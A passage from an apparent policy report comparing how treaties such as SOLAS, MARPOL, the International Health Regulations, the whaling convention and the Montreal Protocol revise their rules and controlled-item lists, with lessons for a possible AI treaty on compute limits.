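Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, an amendment entered into force only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it. Governments adopted amendments in six years between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments received enough acceptances. When a treaty has many parties, two thirds of them is usually more states than were needed to bring the treaty itself into force. In 1974 governments put those amendments into a new convention and included tacit acceptance in it so that future amendments would not require another new convention.

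Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Governments first amended the 1974 SOLAS convention in 1981 and have adopted further changes in most years since. Shipyards and owners struggled to keep up, and by 2014 the pace of change was limited by how quickly the industry could adapt rather than how quickly governments could consent. That year, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed that most SOLAS amendments should take effect together, once every four years. The next such date is 1 January 2028.

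### The steps in SOLAS and MARPOL

South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reproduces article VIII of SOLAS in a schedule. An amendment to most of the technical rules goes through these steps:

1. A government proposes the amendment, and IMO circulates it to all its members and all parties at least six months before the committee considers it.
2. The Maritime Safety Committee debates it. Parties that do not belong to IMO may take part.
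3. The committee adopts it by two thirds of the parties present and voting, with at least a third of all parties in the room.
4. IMO sends the text to every party, which starts a two-year period for objections. Two thirds of those voting can choose a different period when they adopt the amendment, but no shorter than one year.
5. The amendment fails for everyone if more than a third of the parties object within that period, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage (a measure of the size of ships).
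6. Otherwise it counts as accepted, and six months later it binds every party except those that objected.

The fastest route therefore takes 18 months from adoption, or two years from circulation. A government that supports a change but is not ready for it can exempt itself for up to a year without objecting.

Amendments to the articles of SOLAS and to chapter I of its annex (the general provisions on surveys and certificates) still need explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and they bind only the states that accept them. Because the amendment procedure is in an article, governments cannot use tacit acceptance to make the procedure easier.

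MARPOL's equivalent is article 16, reproduced in another South African statute, the *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986). Circulation and adoption work in much the same way. The objection period must last at least ten months, and an amendment enters into force six months after it ends, at least 16 months after adoption. Changes to the articles and entirely new annexes need acceptance by two thirds of the parties with at least half of world tonnage. Amendments to an existing annex are normally accepted tacitly, but the committee may choose explicit acceptance when it adopts them, an option SOLAS does not allow for its technical chapters. A MARPOL party can also declare that an annex amendment will not bind it without its express approval.

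Blocking an amendment takes almost the same number of parties under tacit and explicit acceptance, but only tacit acceptance requires those parties to act. MARPOL's Annex VI, on air pollution, has 108 parties, according to IMO. Under tacit acceptance, 36 of them have to object to stop an amendment. Under explicit acceptance, 72 have to accept it, so 37 can stop it by doing nothing.

The tonnage test gives extra weight to the states whose ships the rules affect. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, so they would need only a few allies to block an amendment.

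Most amendments cause no such trouble. In April 2025 the Marine Environment Protection Committee, which handles MARPOL, adopted new rules for certifying ships' engines, including their test cycles. According to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Third Session* (2025), parties had until 1 September 2026 to object, and the rules would enter into force on 1 March 2027. An AI treaty would need a procedure much like this one to update its test methods.

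### What an objection costs

A state gains little by objecting to a SOLAS amendment. Parties that accepted the amendment need not recognise the certificates of the objecting state's ships on the matters it covers. MARPOL treats an objecting state as a non-party for that amendment, and article 5 requires parties to treat the ships of non-parties no more favourably than their own. A ship registered in an objecting state must therefore still meet the new rule to use the ports of states that accepted it.

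This makes silence a reasonable choice for most governments. It also means that a government strongly opposed to a rule has to block it for everyone, because opting out would do little to protect its trade. The adoption vote is the obvious time to do that, as the dispute over shipping emissions showed.

### The Net-Zero Framework

The Net-Zero Framework is a proposed amendment to MARPOL's Annex VI. It would limit the greenhouse gases that large ocean-going ships emit per unit of energy, and the limit would become stricter every year. A ship that exceeded it would have to obtain credits from cleaner ships, use credits it had saved, or pay into a new fund. The fund would reward low-emission ships and help developing countries.

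On 11 April 2025 the committee approved the draft for circulation by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Approval needed a simple majority, while adoption would need two thirds of the Annex VI parties voting. The April vote would have comfortably met that threshold, since abstentions do not count. But the United States had stayed away, and *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, calls the support "less than impressive" given how many states abstained.

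Adoption of the framework was on the agenda of an extraordinary session from 14 to 17 October 2025. On the second day, the United States asked the committee to switch to explicit acceptance. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports the argument that followed. The United States and Saudi Arabia thought the slower procedure suited such a divisive proposal, and the United States accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to stifle debate. Supporters replied that they had designed the framework around tacit acceptance, that IMO had relied on it for over fifty years and that nobody had questioned it until that day. They also worried about setting a precedent for later amendments. Brazil's delegation said that "explicit acceptance sometimes simply does not work". Most speakers wanted to keep the usual procedure, though China, which had backed the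 framework the day before, appeared to favour the switch.

The drafting group left both procedures in the text as options, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. The committee never chose between them. On the last day, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025) lists several states that had changed their position since April. China and India voted to postpone, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained.

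American pressure probably explains some of this. A week before the vote, the US government outlined possible measures against countries that supported the framework, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping* (2025). An adjournment was also easier to support than a rejection, because it needed only a simple majority and committed nobody to a position on the framework.

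### Why the procedure mattered to the dates

The draft contained fixed calendar dates that made sense only under tacit acceptance. If the committee had adopted it in October 2025, it could have entered into force in March 2027, according to the International Chamber of Shipping's *Support for adoption of IMO Net Zero Framework* (2025). The first year of monitoring would then have begun on 1 January 2028.

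Explicit acceptance would have removed the first date and left the second. If the last of the 72 acceptances had arrived in mid-2029, the amendment would have entered into force at the end of that year with a text requiring ships to meet limits for 2028. BIMCO thought it unclear whether such requirements would apply at all, and could not rule out that some would be retroactive. A vote for explicit acceptance could therefore have made the framework unworkable even if the committee had later adopted it. The adjournment caused some of the same trouble, since a year's delay meant that the dates had to be rewritten anyway. Drafters could have avoided part of this problem by setting deadlines relative to entry into force instead of naming years.

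The delay also held up three uncontroversial changes to Annex VI, including a new emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, because the committee had bundled them with the framework. The committee then separated the changes and adopted them in spring 2026. At the same meeting, according to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026), the United States again asked for explicit acceptance of any greenhouse gas rules, and several other delegations insisted on tacit acceptance.

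The extraordinary session was due to resume on 4 December 2026. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that the regular committee would use that day instead, which ruled out a vote on adoption. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) points out that this was the second deferral.

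Members left with a three-page outline and no legal text. They will negotiate again in April 2027 and could resume the extraordinary session that October, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The outline would start with one emissions target rather than two, and companies could invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes this as a clear weakening.

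The rules would now enter into force in 2029, and the first compliance period would start in January 2030 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to hold a vote, arguing that forcing one could have made it harder to agree on the guidelines and certification arrangements that the rules would depend on.

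### Does a charge on emissions belong in a technical annex?

Under MARPOL, an amendment to an annex must relate to the substance of that annex. The United Arab Emirates argued in 2026 that a mandatory fund fails this kind of test. In its view, IMO is a technical body, and the earlier international funds for oil spill victims were created by separate conventions, so the new fund should be too. Ship & Bunker reported that by November 2026 several delegations were arguing that any mandatory contribution fell outside Annex VI.

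Opponents also worried about how much remained undecided. The October 2025 draft left to later guidelines how the money would be used and who would allocate it. King & Spalding report that some states feared the IMO Secretariat would gain wide discretion without needing the parties' approval.

IMO's legal division, however, advised that MARPOL could contain an economic measure if its parties chose to include one. IMO also says the charge is not a tax, because what a ship pays depends on its performance against the fuel standard and the money does not go to national treasuries. Supporters treat the standard and the fund as one package, arguing that without the fund, poorer countries would bear higher transport costs and get no help with the transition.

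The objection about scope looks fairly weak. Annex VI deals with air pollution, and the payment is a way to comply with an air pollution rule. The committee had already used the annex for contested climate measures. In 2011 it adopted energy-efficiency rules by 49 votes to 5, with China and Saudi Arabia among those against, and the rules took effect through tacit acceptance in January 2013.

The objection about consent is harder to answer. A parliament that approved Annex VI accepted that technical rules would change without its vote, but it is much less clear that it accepted a fund expected to collect vast sums under rules nobody had yet written. A separate treaty would have dealt with this, but it might have taken many years or never entered into force. An AI treaty could face the same dispute if, for example, a committee tried to add licence fees to an annex on compute thresholds. It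 would help if the original treaty listed what the annex may contain and fixed the acceptance procedure, so that opponents couldn't reopen the procedure on the day of the vote.

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations set out how states report and respond to outbreaks that could cross borders. They rely on silence even more heavily than the shipping treaties do, because no number of rejections can block an amendment for the other parties. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopts an amendment, and the WHO's Director-General notifies the parties. The amendment then binds every party that has not rejected it by the deadline. A party may also enter a reservation to exempt itself from part of the amendment.

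Until recently, parties had 18 months to reject an amendment, and it entered into force 24 months after notification. After the first years of the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States led a proposal to shorten these periods, and in May 2022 the Assembly cut them to 10 and 12 months. The old periods still applied to this change, so it took effect only on 31 May 2024. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected it. New Zealand's new coalition government wanted time to test the change against the national interest. A party that rejects the shorter periods keeps the longer ones, so different parties can have different timetables for the same amendment.

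On 1 June 2024 the Assembly adopted a much larger set of amendments by consensus. They created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to help finance poorer countries' preparations. The WHO notified the parties on 19 September 2024, which gave most of them until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, a year earlier than they would have under the old timetable. Eleven of the 196 parties rejected them.

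One of the eleven was the United States, which had joined the consensus under President Biden but rejected the amendments under President Trump, the day before the deadline. In a joint statement, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. objected that the WHO had developed the amendments without enough public input, that the wording was vague, and that the changes gave the WHO more influence over domestic health policy. The two secretaries also warned that the WHO would be able to order lockdowns and travel restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with the regulations, which define the WHO's temporary recommendations as non-binding advice. But they fairly objected that, under this procedure, the amendments would have bound the United States if it had done nothing, even though it was already leaving the WHO.

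This was a success by the standard of the Doha Amendment, since well over 90% of the parties let a substantial change go through in a year. The remaining parties can also carry on without the United States, because when one country reports an outbreak early, all the others benefit, including those that rejected the amendments. A limit on a dangerous or profitable activity works differently, because a state that stays out can take advantage of those that comply.

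### Whaling and the 1982 moratorium

The 1946 whaling convention keeps its catch limits, hunting seasons and protected areas in a schedule that forms part of the treaty. The International Whaling Commission can amend this schedule by three quarters of the votes cast. A change takes effect 90 days after notification unless a government objects. If one does, the change is suspended for all parties for another 90 days, during which other governments can also object. A late objection can extend this period slightly. The change then binds every party that has not objected.

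The extra time to object protects a whaling state from being bound by a limit when a competitor is not. It also makes one objection more likely to lead to others, because a government that would have accepted the limit alongside its rivals gets another chance to refuse after one of them objects.

In July 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985/86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Japan and the Soviet Union had the largest whaling fleets, so the moratorium initially failed to bind the states that mattered most. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did so only after the United States threatened its access to fishing grounds in American waters. Japan kept hunting whales under research permits (the International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme in 2014),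 then left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Norway never withdrew its objection and has lawfully hunted minke whales commercially since 1993.

The right to object may still have been worth having. Without it, the whaling states would have had a strong reason to leave in 1982, and the moratorium did end most commercial whaling. But trade pressure changed Japan's position, and the amendment procedure provided no way to apply it. Most governments in the majority also gave up very little by voting for the moratorium, since many had no whaling industry.

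### When governments can rely on silence

Tacit acceptance works better when little is at stake. Most SOLAS amendments concern equipment and procedures, and changes to a ship's structure apply only to new ships unless governments expressly decide otherwise. But the 2011 efficiency rules suggest that states will also tolerate an expensive change if it raises their competitors' costs by about as much as their own.

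Tacit acceptance depends on reciprocity, which port inspections provide in shipping. Ships have to satisfy inspectors in foreign ports, so their home states gain from common rules and lose by staying out. A model can be trained without passing a foreign inspection, so an AI treaty would have to penalize objections in some other way, such as by restricting access to advanced chips.

Prior consensus also matters, and it has to last until the deadline for objections. The United States reversed its position on the health amendments within 14 months of their adoption, and support for the Net-Zero Framework collapsed in six. Shorter objection periods would reduce this risk but leave parliaments less time to examine a change, and some governments will reject the change for that reason alone.

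For an AI treaty, these conditions favour tacit acceptance for reporting forms, units of measurement and test methods. All parties gain if inspectors use the same up-to-date tests, and few governments would dispute the details. A lower cap on training compute looks more like the whaling moratorium, because the burden would fall on a few states and any of them could object.

If an AI treaty copied the shipping treaties' blocking rule, with computing power in place of tonnage, a state with half of the world's AI computing power could block any amendment alone. The United States probably exceeds that share, while China does not, so the rule would give only one of the two main rivals a veto.

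Slowness is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The table gives the shortest time from adoption (or, for the last two entries, from notification) to entry into force. It also shows how far a fixed compute threshold would drift in that time if training efficiency tripled each year, as Scher and colleagues assume.

| Procedure | Shortest time | Objections that stop the change for everyone | Drift of a fixed compute threshold |
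|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS, technical chapters | 18 months | More than a third of parties, or half of world tonnage | 5.2× |
| MARPOL, annexes | 16 months | A third of parties, or half of world tonnage | 4.3× |
| International Health Regulations since the 2022 change | 12 months | None | 3× |
| Whaling schedule | 90 days | None | 1.3× |

The whaling procedure is by far the quickest and would keep a compute threshold reasonably current. States accepted its short deadlines in a treaty that let any of them refuse a new limit, as the largest whaling states did in 1982.

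## How did the ozone treaty let a vote tighten limits for every party?

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties vote for deeper or faster cuts to chemicals it already controls. These changes, called adjustments, bind every party without ratification, including any that voted against them. An adjustment takes about twice as long as the whaling procedure to bring in a new limit, but states have no right to refuse it.

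The original limits were modest. They covered eight chemicals, halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam) and only froze the use of halons, which were used to put out fires. The negotiators included the adjustment clause because they knew the science was changing quickly, according to *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer 2012* (2012), a history by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). It adds that few of them probably foresaw how much the parties would use the clause.

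### The steps in article 2(9)

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) reproduces the 1987 text. An adjustment goes through these steps:

1. The parties assess the existing controls at least every four years, with the help of expert panels. Any adjustment has to rest on these assessments.
2. The secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
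3. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. Adoption takes two thirds of the parties present and voting, plus a second condition that has changed since 1987.
5. The depositary (the UN Secretary-General, who handles the treaty's formal notices) notifies every party.
6. Six months later the adjustment enters into force for all of them, unless the decision sets another date.

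There is no period for objections, so a government that cannot accept the result has to leave the treaty. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, 1995) includes a depositary's notice that shows the usual timing. The parties adopted the adjustments on 7 December 1995, the depositary sent the notice on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August.

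If training efficiency tripled each year, a fixed compute threshold would drift by a factor of about 2 in those eight months. Over a four-year wait for the next assessment, it would drift by a factor of 81 (3^4). An AI treaty that copied this clause would therefore need assessments at least once a year.

Parties can also adjust how much each chemical counts toward the limits. The protocol multiplies each tonne of a chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, and in 1995 the parties lowered this figure for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. Parties to an AI treaty could use the same procedure to update the conversion between 8-bit and 16-bit operations.

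### Who could block a vote

Under the 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This protected the biggest users, because countries with more than half of consumption could block a cut by voting against it or staying away, no matter how many small states wanted it.

According to UNEP's history, the earlier rule gave the largest users too much power. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) replaced it with a double majority. The two thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries voting (strictly, those that qualify for extra time to comply) and a majority of the other parties voting.

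Which countries the double majority protects depends on who has joined. Two years after the protocol's adoption, fewer than 10 of over 140 developing countries had ratified it, so the richer parties could have reached two thirds without them. Today the developing countries are the larger group. Suppose 150 developing countries and 50 others all vote. The developing countries can block a proposal with 67 votes under the two-thirds rule alone, so they gain nothing from a separate majority. The other 50 gain a great deal, because 25 of them can block a proposal that all 50 together could not block under the two-thirds rule alone.

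In an AI treaty with two dominant powers, both rules could create vetoes. The 1987 rule, applied to computing power, would probably give a veto to the United States alone, like the shipping treaties' tonnage test. If the treaty instead required separate majorities of the states that host frontier training and the states that do not, and the United States and China were the only hosts, each would have a veto, because a majority of two is two. With a third host, the other two hosts could outvote either power.

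The 1987 text also provided that CFC use would be halved from July 1998 unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. The parties never had to use this exception, because they replaced the schedule with a stricter one in 1990. A similar rule would suit an AI treaty, since a state that wanted looser limits could not get them simply by blocking agreement.

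### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment can change limits only for chemicals that the treaty already controls. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. (One sentence in the 1987 text could be read as letting a two-thirds vote add chemicals too, but the London Amendment deleted it.)

In June 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used both procedures at the same meeting in London. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) replaced the partial cut in CFCs and the freeze on halons with a phase-out of both by 2000. The London Amendment extended the controls to more CFCs and two solvents, and created a fund for developing countries. The adjustments entered into force 17 months before the amendment.

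The table compares the two procedures at four meetings. The last column comes from *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers environmental talks.

| Meeting | Adjustments in force for all parties | Amendment in force for parties that ratified | Ratifications of the amendment by September 2007, out of 191 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 7 March 1991 (8 months) | 10 August 1992 (25 months) | 186 |
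| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 23 September 1993 (10 months) | 14 June 1994 (19 months) | 178 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 4 June 1998 (9 months) | 10 November 1999 (26 months) | 157 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 28 July 2000 (8 months) | 25 February 2002 (27 months) | 132 |

The amendments entered into force fairly quickly compared with the Doha Amendment or the Basel Ban, partly because they needed few ratifications. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) notes that the Copenhagen Amendment needed only 20. The remaining parties were slower to ratify. Almost eight years after the Beijing meeting, 59 parties had still not ratified the amendment adopted there.

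The Kigali Amendment has followed the same pattern. It adds hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the protocol's controls. HFCs were introduced as substitutes for the older chemicals and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties adopted the amendment on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify it in August 2026, according to IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). The protocol had 197 parties by 2012, so more than 20 had still not ratified the amendment.

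*Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (Canada Treaty Series, 2019) also makes the HFC limits adjustable. A state that ratifies the Kigali Amendment therefore accepts controls on a new group of gases and agrees in advance to later changes in those controls. On a natural reading, an adjustment to the HFC limits could not bind a state that had never accepted any, so "all parties" means all parties already bound by the controls on that chemical. Staying out restricts a state's trade, however, because the London Amendment treats a state that rejects the controls on a chemical as a non-party for that chemical, and parties must ban trade in it with non-parties.

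For an AI treaty, lowering an existing cap on training compute would be an adjustment, while setting a first limit on run-time compute would be more like adding a chemical to the ozone treaty. The history of halons suggests that it helps to list such quantities from the start, even with weak limits. In 1987 governments could agree only to freeze halons, but because halons were already listed, they could later order a complete phase-out without another round of ratifications.

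### Seven adjustments and no recorded vote

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. In 1992 they moved developed countries' phase-out dates from 2000 to 1996 for CFCs and to 1994 for halons. The halon ban began about three months after the adjustment entered into force, so the date would probably have passed while the parties waited for ratifications.

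The Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* covers the next three rounds. In 1995 the parties agreed that developed countries would phase out methyl bromide by 2010, and two years later they brought the date forward to 2005. In 1999 they limited what developed countries could still produce for developing ones. After those three, the last two rounds concerned hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), another group of CFC substitutes.

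Adjustments don't have to make limits stricter. One adopted in 1995 let developing countries count their ten-year delay from the London dates instead of the earlier Copenhagen ones, which gave them until 2010 to phase out CFCs. Parties to an AI treaty could use a similar clause to raise a compute cap, unless the drafters required a larger majority for that.

UNEP reports that by 2012, when all but the last of the adjustments had been made, the parties had taken every decision by consensus and never used the voting rule. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, because a government that others can outvote has a reason to bargain for better terms instead of refusing. But consensus could equally have come from money and cheap substitutes. Nobody knows whether a powerful state would have obeyed a cut that the others imposed on it.

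### The 2007 deal on HCFCs

HCFCs do less damage to the ozone layer than CFCs, but they still deplete it and are also strong greenhouse gases. Before 2007, developed countries had until 2030 to phase them out and developing countries had until 2040. Developing countries had strongly opposed a faster phase-out when the idea first came up about six years earlier.

When the parties met in Montreal in September 2007, they had six proposals before them, including one from the United States and a joint one from Argentina and Brazil. China, the largest producer, had been the main opponent, arguing that alternatives were lacking and that faster cuts would hurt its economy. Russia also expected difficulties, partly because it could not draw on the treaty's fund, but it did not actively oppose the change.

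After an open discussion, a smaller group negotiated in private from Tuesday to Friday. Much of the argument was about the baseline, the level of use from which countries would measure their cuts. The United States proposed the average for 2008 and 2009. Many developing countries, whose use was growing, wanted 2009 and 2010 or later, which would give them a higher starting point. They got the later baseline in exchange for larger cuts. (A baseline that lies in the future also rewards countries for producing more before it arrives, and an AI treaty that based its caps on future computing power would have the same flaw.)

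The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* sets out the final terms. Developed countries had to cut HCFCs by 75% by 2010, 90% by 2015 and almost completely by 2020. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013, then cut it by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 and almost completely by 2030. Each group kept a small allowance for servicing existing equipment for ten years after its last deadline. In return, the parties agreed that funding for developing countries would be "stable and sufficient to meet all agreed incremental costs".

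Some supporters gave up little. EFCTC (2007), a European industry group, pointed out that the new dates would hardly affect EU countries, which already had stricter rules. The agreement also appealed to governments that wanted to act on climate change outside the climate treaties. *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* reported that the US delegation was especially keen to do so. China's consent mattered most, and it came with commitments on funding and access to alternatives.

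### Ways to soften a binding cut

A party cannot opt out of an adjustment, but the treaty offers other relief. Under the London Amendment, a developing country can give notice that it cannot comply because it has not received enough money or technology. The other parties must then consider its case at their next meeting, and they cannot use the non-compliance procedure against it until they do.

Rich countries have relied on exemptions. The ban on methyl bromide that took effect in 2005 allowed for "critical uses", but in 2003 the parties could not agree on how much to permit, so they held the treaty's first extraordinary meeting in March 2004 and a second in 2005. For 2009 they allowed developed countries about 4,400 tonnes, of which the United States received roughly 90%. The legal force of such decisions was disputed in a US court case. The exemptions are probably part of the reason no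 large state has had to choose between obeying a cut and leaving the treaty.

### Why the treaty succeeded, and whether AI is similar

By 2011 the parties had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 98%. UNEP credits several causes, but it runs the treaty's secretariat and is not a neutral judge. The causes were also all present in one treaty, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

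The small number of CFC producers helped the ozone treaty because a leading producer supported the limits. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and in 1986 the company and a major industry group came out in favour of global limits. A few developers and a few states also control frontier AI, so negotiators of an AI treaty would have few parties to persuade. But if the leading AI developers or their governments opposed a cap, this concentration would make their refusal more damaging.

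The comparison between ozone and AI is weakest on substitutes. People wanted cold food and working fire extinguishers, and did not care which chemical provided them. UNEP thinks governments consistently underestimated how quickly industry could switch. A compute cap would restrict general capability, which is what customers and governments want. Smaller or specialised models could replace frontier models for some purposes, such as reading medical scans, but not for all of them. New substitutes also made each further ozone adjustment easier to accept, whereas states would give up more by keeping a strict compute cap as AI advanced.

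Funding brought developing countries into the treaty. The Multilateral Fund, which the London Amendment created, spent an average of about $120 million a year over its first two decades and paid for new equipment and for ozone offices in 143 countries. A similar fund could attract states without frontier AI, perhaps by offering access to computing power or approved models as well as cash. It would do little to persuade the United States or China. China did accept the HCFC cuts partly in return for funding, but those cuts affected one industry and did not threaten its position as a great power.

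UNEP says the parties never had to enforce the ozone treaty's trade bans, and credits the bans with helping the treaty reach universal membership. The bans would transfer fairly well to an AI treaty, because most states have to import advanced chips and would lose access to them by staying out. But they would be a much weaker threat against a state that can make its own chips or that controls the supply of everyone else's.

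Trusted scientific assessments gave governments a common view of how large the ozone problem was. AI has nothing equivalent, and estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency alone range from 1.6× to 60×. This need not rule out a treaty. In 1985, governments signed the framework convention that preceded the protocol, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer.

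UNEP's list leaves out how much the leading states stood to gain from the limits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that protecting the ozone layer would prevent 6.3 million deaths from skin cancer in the United States by 2065. CFCs offered no military advantage to weigh against that benefit. A government might likewise accept a compute cap if it thought frontier training endangered its own population, but it would also have to believe that its rival was under the same limit.

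Two rivals in that position would probably insist on a voting rule that gave each a veto. Adjustment would then save them only the time needed for ratification, but limits could still change in eight months rather than several years.

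## How are treaty lists of controlled items revised?

The ozone treaty's adjustments work only for chemicals already on its list. Several other treaties make it easier to add new items by keeping their controlled chemicals, drugs or species in an annex that a conference or commission can add to without waiting for every government to ratify. An AI treaty would probably need similar lists, for example of chips that owners must declare or dangerous capabilities that developers must test for.

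### What may go in an annex

Treaties with an easy procedure for adopting annexes usually restrict what later annexes can contain. UNEP's *Article 24*, a draft clause for a treaty on plastic pollution, has typical wording, limiting any annex adopted after the treaty enters into force to "scientific, technical, procedural, or administrative matters". The parties would adopt the annex by consensus or, as a last resort, by three quarters of those voting. Twelve months after it was circulated, it would bind every party that had not given notice of being unable to accept it. Governments can tolerate silence counting as consent because the limit on content is meant to keep very important decisions out of these annexes.

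A technical decision can have large political effects. Suppose an annex to an AI treaty sets how much an 8-bit operation counts towards the cap on training compute. If the parties halved that figure, a developer could do twice as many 8-bit operations under the same cap. Engineers might defend the change as a better measurement, while a rival government would see it as doubling the cap. Both would be right, and calling the change "technical" would not settle the disagreement. The dispute over whether a shipping fund belonged in an annex on air pollution was similar.

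The draft clause restricts new annexes but not the treaty's original ones, which parties can change by the same procedure. The restriction would therefore not cover a compute cap placed in an original annex, however political the cap was.

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention reserves its fast amendment procedure for matters "of an administrative or technical nature". It settles the most important cases in advance by allowing the procedure for all changes to the annex that lists chemicals and excluding the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another's territory at short notice. If a party objects that some other change is not technical, the conference of the parties decides. Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise name the conversion rates and test methods that parties may change quickly, and the inspection rights that they may not.

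### Five lists compared

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that parties must declare and open to inspection. The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts pollutants that persist in the environment. CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, controls trade in listed animals and plants, and the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs controls listed drugs. Under the Rotterdam Convention, exporters of a listed chemical must respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it.

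| List | Who decides, and by what majority | Whom a change binds | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | Executive Council, if no party objects; otherwise the conference, by two thirds if consensus fails | Every party | 180 days after notification |
| Stockholm Convention annexes | Conference, by three quarters if consensus fails | Every party except those that opt out, and those that chose to opt in and have not yet done so | One year after notification |
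| CITES Appendices I and II | Conference, by two thirds of those voting | Every party except those that enter a reservation | 90 days after the meeting |
| 1961 drug convention schedules | A 53-member commission, by a simple majority of those voting | Every party | When the party receives the notice |
| Rotterdam Convention, Annex III | Conference, by consensus only | Every party | On a date the conference sets |

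### Nerve agents, 2018 to 2020

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is hard to pass. A majority of all parties must vote for it, no party may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

Changing the list of chemicals is much easier. Any party can send a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that runs the treaty. The Director-General has 60 days to assess it. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 states, recommends that the parties adopt or reject it. If no party objects in the next 90 days, the recommendation stands; otherwise, the proposal goes to the next session of the conference. An uncontested change takes at most about a year from proposal to entry into force.

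States first used this procedure to change the list after the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The poison, one of the Novichok nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, was not on the list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted the first proposal on 16 October 2018, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

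CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports from the meeting, describes what followed. The Executive Council adopted the first proposal, which covered two families of chemicals, on 14 January 2019. Russia had proposed five other families. Many members were content with four of them but doubted that the fifth met the criteria, and the Council voted the proposal down on 25 February. On 9 April, Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both went to the conference. Russia then revised its fifth family, and the United States and Britain responded favourably.

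The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November, according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). They entered into force for every party on 7 June 2020, and OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives the final wording. The convention had been in force since 1997, but this was the annex's first update, according to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

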